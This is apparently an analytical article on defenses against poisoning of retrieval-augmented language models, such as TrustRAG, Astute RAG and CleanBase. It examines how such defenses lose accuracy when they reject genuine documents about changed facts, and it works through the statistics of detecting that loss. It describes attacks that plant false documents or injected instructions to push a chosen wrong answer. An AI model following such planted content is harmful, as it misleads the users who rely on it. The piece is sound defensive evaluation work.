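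Unlike the other sets, HotpotQA also requires several reasoning steps. A question might ask for the birthplace of a film's director, where one article names the director and another gives the birthplace. The two articles neither agree nor conflict, so a model following Astute RAG's prompt may put them in separate groups and propose an answer from each group alone. That would lower the score even if the memory passage did no harm. RobustRAG's results support this explanation, since it has no memory passage but answers from each document separately. With Mistral Nemo, it scores 24 points below plain RAG on HotpotQA, against 12 on NQ and 10 on MS-MARCO. With Llama, the losses are 17, 10 and 7, though with GPT-4o it loses 25 points or more on all three sets. The table doesn't show how much the memory passage and the multi-step questions each contribute to the loss.

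### What memory contributes to TrustRAG's score

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG matches plain RAG with Mistral Nemo and beats it by 2 or 3 points with the other models. Taken alone, this would be good evidence that a memory-based defense can keep the documents a model needs.

In another experiment in the TrustRAG paper, Zhou and colleagues planted five false documents for each HotpotQA question and set the retriever to return five documents. It returned 98.6% of the planted documents, which left almost no room for genuine ones. TrustRAG's filter then let through only about 1% of the planted documents, so the model had to answer almost entirely from memory. TrustRAG still answered 75% of the questions correctly with Mistral Nemo, 67% with Llama and 81% with GPT-4o. With five genuine documents it scored 78%, 74% and 84%, so the genuine documents added only 3, 7 and 3 points.

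Llama scored 38% on these questions alone but, oddly, 67% inside TrustRAG with practically no documents. Writing a passage first may help the model recall facts that it misses when asked directly. If the scorer only checks whether the expected words appear, a longer answer also has more chances to include them. Whatever the reason, the no-retrieval row seems to understate what TrustRAG can get from memory. The better baseline for a memory-based defense is its own score when the documents are useless.

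Even with no poisoned documents planted, the filter discarded some genuine ones, keeping 85.0% on NQ, 81.8% on HotpotQA and 70.6% on MS-MARCO. Running the filter without the second stage lowered clean accuracy from 82% to 76% for GPT-4o on HotpotQA, and from 71% to 65% for Llama on NQ. Adding the second stage raised accuracy to 84% and 82% respectively, above the original scores.

The memory passage does most of that work, as a test with Llama shows. When Zhou and colleagues removed the passage and kept the rest of TrustRAG, clean accuracy was below plain RAG on all three sets:

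| Llama 3.1 8B, no poison | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 71% | 71% | 79% |
| TrustRAG without the memory passage | 64% | 67% | 75% |
| TrustRAG | 82% | 74% | 85% |

So the rest of the pipeline lowers clean accuracy by 4 to 7 points, and the passage raises it by 7 to 18. The passage adds least on HotpotQA, where Llama's own knowledge is weakest. It can make up for the loss only when Llama's memory holds the right answer. If a question asks about a fact that has changed, nothing would make up for discarding the document with the new value.

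TrustRAG's advantage also depends on the retriever. The main table uses Contriever. Zhou and colleagues repeated the clean test with Contriever-MS and ANCE, and plain RAG improved on NQ with both. Each cell gives plain RAG first, then TrustRAG.

| Retriever, clean NQ | Mistral Nemo | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 69 → 69 | 71 → 82 | 76 → 84 |
| Contriever-MS | 79 → 70 | 79 → 85 | 84 → 84 |
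| ANCE | 77 → 70 | 72 → 86 | 85 → 83 |

With Mistral Nemo, better retrieval raises plain RAG's accuracy by 8 to 10 points, while TrustRAG stays at 70%, the same as the model scores with no retrieval. False rejections could explain this, although with only 100 questions the match may be partly luck. With GPT-4o, TrustRAG's eight-point lead over plain RAG disappears, while with Llama TrustRAG stays 6 to 14 points ahead throughout. Across all three question sets, TrustRAG scores 1 to 9 points below plain RAG in seven of the 18 comparisons that use the two additional retrievers. Five of those seven are with Mistral Nemo.

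Zhou and colleagues conclude that TrustRAG does not degrade performance even when all documents are clean. They base this on a test of Llama on NQ with 1 to 20 documents, and the conclusion holds better for Llama than for the other models.

### Did the models already know the answers?

If both papers had tested only questions that the models could already answer, their clean scores couldn't measure false rejections. TrustRAG's NQ questions come close to this. Besides the flat retrieval gains, the evidence is that Mistral Nemo, tested without documents in both papers, answered 70% of TrustRAG's NQ questions correctly and 29.8% of Astute RAG's. Scoring rules may account for some of this large gap, but TrustRAG's 100 questions were probably much easier to answer from memory.

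Wang and colleagues used a broader mix of 1,042 questions. Their reported percentages are consistent with 295 questions from NQ, 283 from TriviaQA, 286 from BioASQ and 178 from PopQA, which add up to that total. Each cell below gives the percentage correct without retrieval, with plain RAG and with Astute RAG, in that order.

| Model | NQ | TriviaQA | BioASQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.1 / 44.4 / 52.2 | 82.0 / 76.7 / 84.1 | 50.4 / 58.0 / 60.1 | 29.8 / 36.0 / 44.4 |
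| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.8 / 42.7 / 50.2 | 80.2 / 76.0 / 81.6 | 45.8 / 55.2 / 58.0 | 25.3 / 33.7 / 40.5 |
| Mistral Large | 46.8 / 43.1 / 50.2 | 79.5 / 77.4 / 82.7 | 43.7 / 55.9 / 58.4 | 24.7 / 36.0 / 42.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 29.8 / 39.3 / 42.7 | 67.8 / 66.8 / 73.9 | 34.3 / 49.0 / 49.3 | 23.0 / 32.6 / 32.6 |

On NQ and TriviaQA, retrieval lowered the scores of the three larger models, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noisy search results and to questions that the models could already answer. On BioASQ and PopQA, where no model scored above 51% from memory, retrieval raised every model's score by 6 to 15 points, and Astute RAG never fell below plain RAG. This is the best evidence against the charge. It also suggests that the HotpotQA losses don't mean Astute RAG does badly whenever documents matter, since it did well here, where a single document is enough.

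Astute RAG's lead over plain RAG was smaller, however, on BioASQ, the set on which retrieval helped each of the four models most. It was only 0.3 to 2.8 points there, against 3.4 to 7.8 on NQ. Other methods beat Astute RAG on BioASQ with all four models. USC, which samples several answers and combines them, scored higher with Claude, Gemini and Mistral Large, using about three times as many tokens. With Mistral Nemo, a method that lets the model switch between answering with and without documents scored 51.8%, against 49.3% for Astute RAG. On PopQA, Astute RAG's lead over plain RAG was 6 to 8 points with the larger models and zero with Mistral Nemo.

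However, PopQA and BioASQ mostly test gaps in a model's memory, and a model with a gap can write "I don't know" instead of a memory passage. Outdated answers are harder to handle, but the no-retrieval score does not distinguish them from gaps.

Wang and colleagues also grouped their questions by retrieval precision, the share of the ten passages that contain the right answer. Claude did better with Astute RAG at every precision level, so the method improved accuracy on poor search results without reducing it on good ones. When precision is high, many passages contain the right answer and can outweigh a single memory passage. When a fact has just changed, however, precision is low and the model is confident in its outdated answer.

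The other two datasets in the Astute RAG evaluation are less useful for measuring false rejections. Astute RAG improved the long answers on ASQA, but the questions there are ambiguous rather than outdated. From RGB, Wang and colleagues used only the part that tests noise and gave Claude five passages per question, none of which contained the answer. Plain RAG scored more than 50 points below Claude without retrieval, and Astute RAG came close to Claude without retrieval. A system does best on this test by ignoring every document, so the test can't measure whether a defense rejects good ones.

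### RedditQA and RAMDocs

Zhou and colleagues describe RedditQA and RAMDocs as tests under real-world conditions. The documents in RedditQA are Reddit posts with naturally occurring mistakes. Plain RAG answered 27.3% of the questions correctly and gave the wrong answer from the posts on 43.8%. TrustRAG with Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.2% correctly and reduced the wrong answers to 11.9%. The gain is large, but the errors come from the documents, so TrustRAG benefits from rejecting them. Zhou and colleagues don't report the model's RedditQA score without documents, so it is unclear how much of the 72.2% came from the model's memory.

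RAMDocs is more useful because a system scores better on it by keeping documents. It comes from the MADAM-RAG paper by Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind Astute RAG. They collected 500 ambiguous questions, such as the one about Michael Jordan's year of birth. On average, each question has 2.2 valid answers and comes with about 5.5 documents, 3.8 of which support a valid answer. The rest are irrelevant or contain a plausible wrong answer that the team substituted for the right one. A reply counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the planted ones.

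With Llama 3.3 70B, the scores in the TrustRAG paper are as follows:

| Method | Correct on RAMDocs |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 5.8% |
| Plain RAG | 32.6% |
| Astute RAG | 31.8% |
| MADAM-RAG | 34.4% |
| TrustRAG | 39.6% |

TrustRAG beat plain RAG by 7 points on questions the model could rarely answer fully from memory, so it must have let many genuine documents through. But the 5.8% partly reflects the scoring. Without documents, a model tends to give one valid answer to an ambiguous question, which earns nothing under this rule, so its memory is often incomplete rather than wrong. A document about the other Michael Jordan adds an answer without showing that the first one is false. TrustRAG's gain also combines the effects of rejecting altered documents and of handling genuine ones, so it could include some losses on the genuine ones.

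Astute RAG did badly on ambiguous questions with a smaller model. In the MADAM-RAG paper, GPT-4o-mini scored 25.0% on RAMDocs with plain RAG and 13.0% with Astute RAG. On AmbigDocs, the set of ambiguous questions from which RAMDocs derives, the scores were 51.5% and 15.0%. AmbigDocs contains no planted errors, so Astute RAG lost those 36.5 points on genuine documents. The loss on AmbigDocs was 7.4 points with Llama 3.3 70B and 1.4 with a Qwen model. Astute RAG ends by picking one answer, while the scoring requires every correct answer, so its design can explain the loss without any conflict between the documents and the model's memory. These are still false rejections, in the sense that users didn't receive correct answers that genuine documents supported.

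### What the 80% conflict score leaves open

Wang and colleagues' analysis of questions where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers with and without documents conflicted is the closest either paper comes to a direct test of false rejection. On these roughly 200 questions (19.2% of the total), the answer from memory was right in 47.4% of cases and the answer from the documents in 52.6%. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80%, more than any other method compared.

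They report this 80% only for both directions together. Let a_m be Astute RAG's accuracy when memory is right and a_d its accuracy when the documents are right. Then

0.474 · a_m + 0.526 · a_d = 0.80.

Neither accuracy can exceed 1. If Astute RAG resolved every memory-right conflict correctly, a_m would be 1 and

a_d = (0.80 − 0.474) / 0.526 ≈ 0.62.

If it resolved every document-right conflict correctly, a_d would be 1 and a_m would be about 0.58. The published figure is therefore consistent with any accuracy on document-right conflicts from about 62% to 100%. The lower end is uncertain because the pooled figure is approximate. It would be 52% if the pooled figure were 75%, and 71% if the pooled figure were 85%.

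By definition, plain RAG is right on every document-right conflict and wrong on every memory-right one, so it gets about 53 of every 100 conflicts right. Astute RAG could reach 80 by correcting all 47 answers that bad documents had spoiled and losing 20 that good documents had supplied, or by correcting 27 and losing none. The first system would be more likely to fail a user who asks about a recent change, because the model's memory may be out of date.

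The overall scores don't show which reading is closer to the truth. An 80% success rate on conflicts adds about 5.3 points of overall accuracy over plain RAG, and Astute RAG's total lead with Claude was 6.2 points, so conflicts account for most of the gain under either reading. In Pham and Tran's GRACE benchmark, Astute RAG scored well below other methods when the context was correct, which suggests that it loses some accuracy on such questions, though that test used a different model and a different kind of document.

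Astute RAG could score below 62% on questions whose answers have changed. Wang and colleagues measured that figure on roughly 100 questions that Claude answered wrongly from memory for any reason, whether its answer was outdated or it had never known the right one.

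## How large a loss on changed facts can an average clean score hide?

A defense can lose most of its correct answers on changed facts while its clean accuracy goes up, if changed facts make up only a small part of the test set and the defense does slightly better on the other questions.

### The average as a weighted sum

Let s be the share of changed-fact questions in a test set, meaning questions whose correct answer changed after the model's training ended. If a system's accuracy is C on those questions and U on the unchanged ones, its clean accuracy is

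A = (1 − s) · U + s · C.

Now write this once for plain RAG and once for the defended system, and subtract. If the defense gains G points on unchanged questions and loses L points on changed ones, clean accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − s) · G − s · L.

Suppose plain RAG scores 80% on questions about both unchanged and changed facts, while the defended system scores 84% on unchanged facts and 30% on changed ones. Then G is 4 and L is 50. If 5% of the questions concern changed facts, the defended system averages 0.95 × 84 + 0.05 × 30 = 81.3%, which is 1.3 points above plain RAG despite the 50-point loss on changed facts.

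Setting Δ to zero gives the break-even share, G / (G + L), which is 4/54 or about 7.4% here. The defense raises clean accuracy below that share and lowers it above. The table shows the largest loss on changed facts that a given gain elsewhere can cancel out, with plain RAG at 80%.

| Share of changed facts | Gain of 2 points elsewhere | Gain of 4 points | Gain of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | any loss | any loss | any loss |
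| 5% | 38 points | 76 points | any loss |
| 10% | 18 points | 36 points | 72 points |
| 20% | 8 points | 16 points | 32 points |

An 8-point gain is realistic, since Zhou and colleagues report one for TrustRAG with GPT-4o on NQ.

The average change Δ does not determine the loss L, because Δ also depends on the gain G. If changed facts make up 5% of the test set, a rise of 1.3 points is consistent with a gain of 4 points and a loss of 50, or with a gain of about 1.4 and no loss. If the test set has no changed facts, as was probably true of TrustRAG's frozen collections, s is zero and L has no effect on the score.

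The example gives plain RAG a generous score on changed facts. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) found that retrieval systems with an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia were about 15 points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed since the training data was collected. A lower starting score for plain RAG doesn't change the formula, which uses only differences, but it limits how many points a defense can lose.

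### How much noise is in a score?

Test sets are also small enough for chance to matter. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. If each answer is marked right or wrong, the score of a system that gets a share p of n questions right has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 questions at 80% accuracy, this is 4 points, so the 95% interval is about 8 points either way. TrustRAG's main test sets have about 100 questions. If two such systems answer separate sets of 100 questions, the interval for the difference between their scores is about 11 points either way.

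The usual formula for the number of questions each system needs, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

According to *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 questions per system. *evalci* cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that standard language test sets are too small to detect many of the differences that papers report as significant.

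A fall from 80% to 30% is far easier to detect. The formula gives 12 questions per system, and although it is crude for such small numbers, even double that is only 24. A few dozen changed-fact questions, scored separately, would therefore reveal the loss in the example. Averaging over more questions with the same mix would not, because the average would only get closer to 81.3%.

Random sampling does not guarantee even those few dozen. If 5% of a large pool concerns changed facts, a sample of 100 questions contains five on average, but about one sample in eight contains two or fewer.

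These calculations also assume the questions are independent. Miller shows that when questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, the true standard error can be three times the naive one. Changed-fact questions easily form such groups. "Who runs Apple?" and "Who succeeded Tim Cook?" depend on the same event, so a defense that rejects the news will probably get both wrong. The remedy is to resample whole events when computing the confidence interval, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases.

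### Why the same questions should go to both systems

Some questions are hard for every system. If plain RAG and the defended system answer the same questions, that shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller calls the resulting gain in precision "free" and recommends the paired comparison wherever practical.

For answers marked right or wrong, only the questions on which the systems disagree affect the comparison. Let b be the number that plain RAG gets right and the defended system gets wrong, and c the number for the reverse. Clean accuracy then changes by (c − b)/n. If d is the share of questions on which the systems disagree, the number needed to detect a difference of δ is

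n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − δ²) / δ².

Two unrelated systems that score 80% and 75% would disagree on 35% of the questions, and the formula again gives about 1,090 questions. But a defense usually shares its model and retriever with plain RAG, so the two should disagree much less often. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 620 questions at 20% disagreement and about 310 at 10%.

McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. If the defense made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of at least b losses among b + c disagreements would be

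p = Σ C(b + c, j) · 0.5^(b + c), summed over j from b to b + c,

where C(b + c, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from b + c. This is the one-sided value. Doubling the smaller tail gives the two-sided one.

In the example with 1,000 questions, 50 of them about changed facts, we assume for simplicity that all disagreements within each kind of question go the same way.

| Questions | Plain RAG correct | Defended correct | Lost (b) | Gained (c) | Two-sided p |
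|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 950 | 760 | 798 | 0 | 38 | below 0.000001 |
| Changed, 50 | 40 | 15 | 25 | 0 | below 0.000001 |
| All, 1,000 | 800 | 813 | 25 | 38 | about 0.13 |

The defense strongly affects both kinds of question, but the two effects nearly cancel. A paper that tested only the bottom row would report a small, non-significant improvement.

Some disagreements are noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. In the thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, results on 8 of 72 items differed between batches after a restart, which is more than the smallest effect the test could detect. The thesis therefore ran controls in the same batch as the systems it compared them with wherever a restart could have distorted the result. Averaging several answers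 to each question also reduces this noise. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly, averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of a score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A non-significant fall in clean accuracy may mean that the defense is harmless, or that the test was too small to detect the harm. For example, in the thesis's attack experiments, accuracy on 150 questions that the attacker had not targeted was four points lower with the poisoned collection than with the clean one. Thirteen answers changed from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right, and McNemar's test gave a one-sided p of 0.132. The 95% interval ran from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 9.1, so the thesis called the result inconclusive instead of claiming that accuracy was unaffected.

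In a non-inferiority test, researchers choose a margin M, the largest loss they would accept, and start from the assumption that the defense's true loss is at least M. The defense passes only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval for the change in accuracy is above −M, so it tends to fail when the test is small and noisy.

Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, or they could set it just beyond whatever loss they found. The thesis registered a five-point margin before its first attack run. One version of its retrieval filter changed clean accuracy by 0.0 points, with a lower bound of −4.64, so it passed by 0.36 points. A version that used a different path through the system's knowledge graph lost 32 points and failed.

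Two systems can score the same on 100 questions and still fail a test with a five-point margin. If they disagree on ten questions, five each way, the lower bound on the difference in accuracy is −1.645 × √(0.10/100), or −5.2 points. At that rate of disagreement, researchers would need about 250 questions for an 80% chance of passing when there is no real loss. For a two-point margin, they would need about 1,500.

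A defended system can stay within a margin on average accuracy and still lose accuracy on changed facts. Suppose 5% of the questions concern changed facts, plain RAG answers 80% of those correctly, and the defended system answers none of them correctly but matches plain RAG on everything else. The average falls by four points, which is within a five-point margin. The changed-fact questions therefore need their own margin and sample. With a ten-point margin, and if the two systems disagree on 20% of these questions, a sample of about 125 would be enough.

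The filter that passed in the thesis had the same weakness. It favors documents on an approved list, and every document in the clean collection was on that list, so the filter could not displace any genuine document. According to the thesis, it caused no loss "by construction" on this benchmark.

### How much of retrieval's benefit survives?

A five-point loss matters more when retrieval had added ten points than when it had added forty. A ratio takes this into account. If N is the accuracy without retrieval, P the accuracy of plain RAG and D the accuracy of the defended system, the retained benefit is

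R = (D − N) / (P − N).

A value of 1 means the defended system keeps all of retrieval's benefit, and 0 means it does no better than the model alone. The ratio is meaningful only if retrieval helps, as these results for Astute RAG from the TrustRAG paper show.

| Test | No retrieval (N) | Plain RAG (P) | Astute RAG (D) | Retained benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 38 | 71 | 65 | 0.82 |
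| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ | 70 | 71 | 75 | 5 |
| Mistral Nemo, NQ | 70 | 69 | 72 | −2 |
| GPT-4o, NQ | 76 | 76 | 81 | undefined |

Only the ratio of 0.82 is meaningful. With GPT-4o, the denominator is zero. With Llama on NQ, the denominator is one point, and the ratio would have changed from 5 to −5 if plain RAG had answered two more questions wrongly. With Mistral Nemo, the ratio is negative even though Astute RAG beat both alternatives. Researchers should therefore report the ratio only when the interval for P − N is clearly above zero, and should report all three scores with it.

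Other ratios of this kind can also be unstable. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* reports the relative gain from retrieval on questions whose answers can change. The gain is between −6% and 30% on five question sets, but −70% on the sixth, where such questions make up only 0.1% of the total. The paper marks the sixth result as being of limited use.

The ratio also rises when a defense improves the model's use of its own memory. With Llama on HotpotQA, TrustRAG's retained benefit is 1.09, which looks perfect, but genuine documents added only seven points to its score, compared with 33 for plain RAG.

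On changed-fact questions these problems mostly go away, because the model's memory is out of date and N is close to zero. In the running example, R for these questions is 30/80, or 0.38. If the model alone scores 70% on the unchanged questions, N for the whole set is 66.5%, and R is (81.3 − 66.5) / (80 − 66.5), or 1.10. The whole-set R is also an average and hides the loss on changed facts, so researchers have to compute R separately for them.

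### Are changed facts too rare to matter?

A defense that raises the average could still be a good trade if few users ask about changed facts, but the published shares of such questions vary widely.

Zhang and Choi had annotators label questions from four sets, including the search queries in NQ and MS-MARCO. In every set, at least 10% of the questions had answers that depend on when they are asked, and the highest share was about 30%. Most of the factual questions that *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* collected from testers of a chat assistant had answers that can change, so the researchers generated 1,449 questions with stable answers to balance the set.

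However, requests for specific information made up only 18.3% of ChatGPT conversations in a 2025 analysis by Chatterji and colleagues, cited in *How2Everything* (2026). If 10% to 30% of those depend on the date, date-dependent requests make up only about 2% to 5% of all conversations, which supports the operator's case.

But a request to edit a letter often involves no retrieval, so the share that matters is the one among questions that reach the retriever, which is probably higher. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* also recorded when GPT-4o chose to search the web, and whether a question's answer could change predicted that choice more than twice as well as any measure of the model's uncertainty.

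Not every answer that can change has changed since the model was trained. Zhang and Choi found that a large proportion of previous answers had held for about a year. Suppose that half of the changeable answers have changed since training ended. The 10% to 30% range then becomes 5% to 15%, which includes the 7.4% break-even share. The same defense could therefore raise one operator's average and lower another's, and each would need to measure the share in their own logs to know which applies to them.

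Even below break-even, people who ask about recent changes bear the whole loss, and they need retrieval most because the model's memory doesn't include those changes. The share of questions about changed facts also grows as a deployed model ages. If it starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point a month, the defense in the example passes break-even after about 15 months, while its score on a fixed test set stays at 81.3%.

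## What happens when defenses are tested on changed facts and wrongly rejected documents?

*CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that TrustRAG often discards highly relevant genuine documents, and that its answers get worse on questions about such documents. The researchers chose questions whose source documents were at risk of rejection, instead of relying only on a public dataset's questions. Another 2026 paper tests Astute RAG on questions whose answers change from year to year. Neither paper measures how often a memory-based defense rejects true reports of events after the model's training, but both come closer than the original papers did.

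### TrustRAG on documents that users need

CleanBase is a defense that cleans a document collection before anyone queries it. It links documents whose embeddings are unusually similar, then deletes groups of three or more in which every document is linked to every other. Jin and colleagues compared it with several other defenses, including TrustRAG, for which they used the official code. Their experiments used open-weight language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a retriever that returned five documents per question.

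Their first test used up to 500 ordinary questions from each of six collections, with no attack. They report recall, which is the share of a question's known source documents that the system retrieves and keeps. They also report "accuracy", which is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the system's answer and a reference answer that GPT-4o-mini writes from the source documents. "Answer similarity" is a better name for this score, because it isn't the share of questions answered correctly.

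Ordinary questions may not depend on any document that a defense rejects, so Jin and colleagues added a second test. They ran CleanBase and two other detectors, PromptGuard and DataSentinel, which are language models trained to spot injected instructions. They sampled 500 genuine documents that at least one of the three wrongly flagged, and had GPT-4o-mini write a question that each document answers. The scores are consistent with a sample of about 500 documents for each of the larger collections and only 23 for SciFact, the smallest.

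Each cell gives the score without a defense first, then the score with TrustRAG.

| Collection | Ordinary questions: recall | Ordinary questions: answer similarity | Flagged documents: recall | Flagged documents: answer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 48.4 → 36.0 | 79.6 → 71.1 | 94.4 → 71.8 | 83.7 → 72.9 |
| HotpotQA | 51.7 → 35.7 | 68.5 → 60.3 | 96.4 → 31.6 | 83.3 → 74.0 |
| FiQA (finance) | 23.8 → 23.1 | 75.7 → 68.1 | 78.6 → 73.8 | 78.4 → 74.1 |
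| ArguAna (arguments) | 55.4 → 41.4 | 68.9 → 69.7 | 95.2 → 84.4 | 81.9 → 76.1 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 81.6 → 81.6 | 80.7 → 73.5 | 100.0 → 91.3 | 87.7 → 78.7 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 62.5 → 49.3 | 75.0 → 70.9 | 98.2 → 31.6 | 85.3 → 73.1 |
| Average | 53.9 → 44.5 | 74.7 → 69.0 | 93.8 → 64.1 | 83.4 → 74.8 |

On the questions written from flagged documents, TrustRAG lost about a third of the source documents on average, and two thirds on HotpotQA and FEVER. Jin and colleagues did not choose these documents to disadvantage TrustRAG, which played no part in the flagging. PromptGuard wrongly flagged most of them. It flags 36% of all genuine documents in NQ, and after it filtered that collection, only 1.4% of the source documents reached the model. A document that PromptGuard flags as an injected instruction may also break TrustRAG's rule against text that resembles manipulative instructions,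 which could make TrustRAG's loss larger than on a random sample.

TrustRAG's answer similarity was 74.8, only one point above the 73.8 that a system using PromptGuard scored after losing nine tenths of the source documents. CleanBase scored 82.8 on the same questions. The useful range of this score is therefore roughly 74 to 83, and TrustRAG is near the bottom of it. TrustRAG and CleanBase both held attack success to about 9% on average.

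The scores also suggest which part of TrustRAG lowers answer quality. Recall measures only the filter's effect, because the later stages merge the documents into a new text. On SciFact's ordinary questions, the filter removed no source documents, but answer similarity still fell by 7 points. On FiQA, recall fell by less than one point and similarity by nearly 8. With NQ's flagged documents, TrustRAG kept 72% of the source documents but scored slightly below PromptGuard, which kept almost none. Missing documents can't explain these losses, so they must arise after the filter.

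However, the memory check isn't the only possible explanation. TrustRAG uses its own prompts, while the undefended system is instructed to keep answers short. A correct answer that is longer or worded differently is less similar to the reference. Counting right and wrong answers would settle this. It would also suit changed facts better, because an answer naming Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive and one naming John Ternus differ in only two words, and their embeddings are probably close.

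Jin and colleagues also tested their own reimplementation of ReliabilityRAG, but only on NQ. ReliabilityRAG has the model answer from each document separately, looks for contradictions between the answers, and keeps a consistent set that favors highly ranked documents. It has no memory passage. Answer similarity fell by 2.4 points on ordinary questions and 2.5 on the flagged documents, compared with 8.5 and 10.8 for TrustRAG. But ReliabilityRAG gave little protection in that test. A simple attack that plants an instruction to give the wrong answer succeeded on 85% of the questions, compared with 95% with no defense and 2% with TrustRAG.

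### What clustering can remove without a memory check

Some defenses use only document similarity, so any loss they cause does not come from the model's memory. They are useful for comparison with TrustRAG's filter, which discarded 15% to 29% of genuine documents in the TrustRAG paper's clean tests.

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, retrieve ten documents instead of five, drop near-duplicates, group the rest by similarity and remove at most one group. A group must have at least three members to qualify. Its suspicion score is

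S = r · log(size + 1) · 1/(σ + ε),

where r is the similarity between the question and the center of the group, σ is the average distance of the members from that center, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The group with the highest score goes.

With five planted documents per question, GuardRAG wrongly removed 0% to 10% of the genuine documents, depending on the attack and dataset. MS-MARCO had the highest rates and HotpotQA the lowest. These rates don't depend on the choice of language model, because the filter runs before the language model does. With GPT-5 as the model, the system still answered 87% to 99% of the attacked questions correctly.

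Those rates come from a situation that favors the method, though. When an attacker has planted five similar documents, they form the most suspicious group, and the filter keeps the genuine ones. Without an attack, any group the filter finds is made up of genuine documents. Jiao and colleagues foresaw this and capped the distance at which documents may be grouped, so that the filter leaves ordinary search results alone. But three honest reports of the same appointment are relevant to the question, close together and numerous enough to form a group. The Apple example had only two near-identical news stories, one short of the minimum. A third outlet carrying a reworded version of the agency's text could put all three at risk of removal.

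Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, describe a defense called RAGDefender that is less cautious when nothing is wrong. For questions that a single passage can answer, it divides the k retrieved passages into two clusters, the smaller of which has n_min members. It then counts the passages that contain more than half of the most important shared terms, and estimates the number of planted passages as

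N = n_min if at most half of the passages contain them, and N = k − n_min otherwise.

A cluster has at least one member, so N is never zero, and the rule counts at least one passage as planted in every search, even a clean one. If most passages share the same vocabulary, the rule labels the larger cluster as planted.

The second stage decides which N passages to discard. It finds the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs (or one pair, if N is 1) and ranks each passage by how often it appears in them. Suppose the program groups the five documents about Apple into three that name Ternus and two that name Cook, and four of the five share most of the key terms. Then N is 3, and the two near-identical news stories almost certainly form one of the three most similar pairs. This example is derived from the published rule, not from measured losses, and the program might group documents from a real search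 differently. Still, evaluations of RAGDefender should include clean results where several sources agree on something new.

Jin and colleagues' defense, CleanBase, wrongly flagged 1.8% of NQ's genuine documents, about 48,000, yet answer similarity on ordinary questions fell by only 0.6 points. They attribute the small drop to redundancy, since other documents contained the same knowledge. Redundancy also helped against PoisonedRAG in the enlarged collections that Zhang and colleagues built. With no defense in place, accuracy under attack rose from 27% to 65% on NQ and from 13% to 64% on HotpotQA.

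When a fact has changed recently, few documents report the change, so a defense that deletes groups of similar documents can remove them all at once.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the broadest comparison of its kind from 2025, covers 13 attacks and 7 defenses. Defenses that change the prompt or the retrieval step gave limited protection against attempts to plant a chosen answer, and defenses that detect planted documents had almost no effect. Hybrids of the two did best but only partly worked. The questions come from NQ, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO, SQuAD and BoolQ, and from larger versions of the same five. They all have fixed answers, so the benchmark doesn't show how defenses treat genuine updates.

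### Astute RAG on answers that change from year to year

*RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of questions whose answers change over time and tests Astute RAG on it. The benchmark has 500 questions, such as "Who is the President of the United States?", each with a correct answer for each of several years (Barack Obama for 2015, Donald Trump for 2018). For every question and year, it includes the top 50 web pages from Google Search. A language model, DeepSeek, invented a wrong answer for each year and wrote a false page to support it.

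A test goes through the years in order, giving the system the genuine pages for each year. The attacked version adds a false page, or a page with an injected instruction, at rank 1, 25 or 50. The system has to replace last year's answer when the genuine pages support a new one, while ignoring the fabricated answer. The correct answer changes in 68.3% of adjacent-year pairs. It never changes for 22.2% of the questions, so part of the benchmark tests whether a system can keep an answer that is still correct.

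Astute RAG and the other existing defenses don't account for earlier years, so Chen and colleagues adapted them in two ways. One keeps all pages from earlier years and puts the new ones in front, and the other keeps only the system's previous answer and adds it to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no attack. For GPT-4o and Grok-4-fast, Chen and colleagues report one set of results and don't say which adaptation they used.

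| Model and adaptation | Plain RAG | Astute RAG | InstructRAG | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, all earlier pages | 70.8 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 67.5 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek, previous answer only | 70.7 | 64.2 | 83.1 | 59.9 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o | 56.1 | 58.9 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 |
| Grok-4-fast | 44.2 | 25.3 | 46.8 | 50.0 | 52.7 | 56.7 |

Astute RAG scored about 3 points above plain RAG in two rows, 6.5 below in another and 19 below with Grok-4-fast. The gains could be due to chance, but the 19-point loss is too large for that. If two systems disagree on 20% of 500 questions, the 95% interval for the difference is about 4 points either way, though having several years per question would narrow it somewhat.

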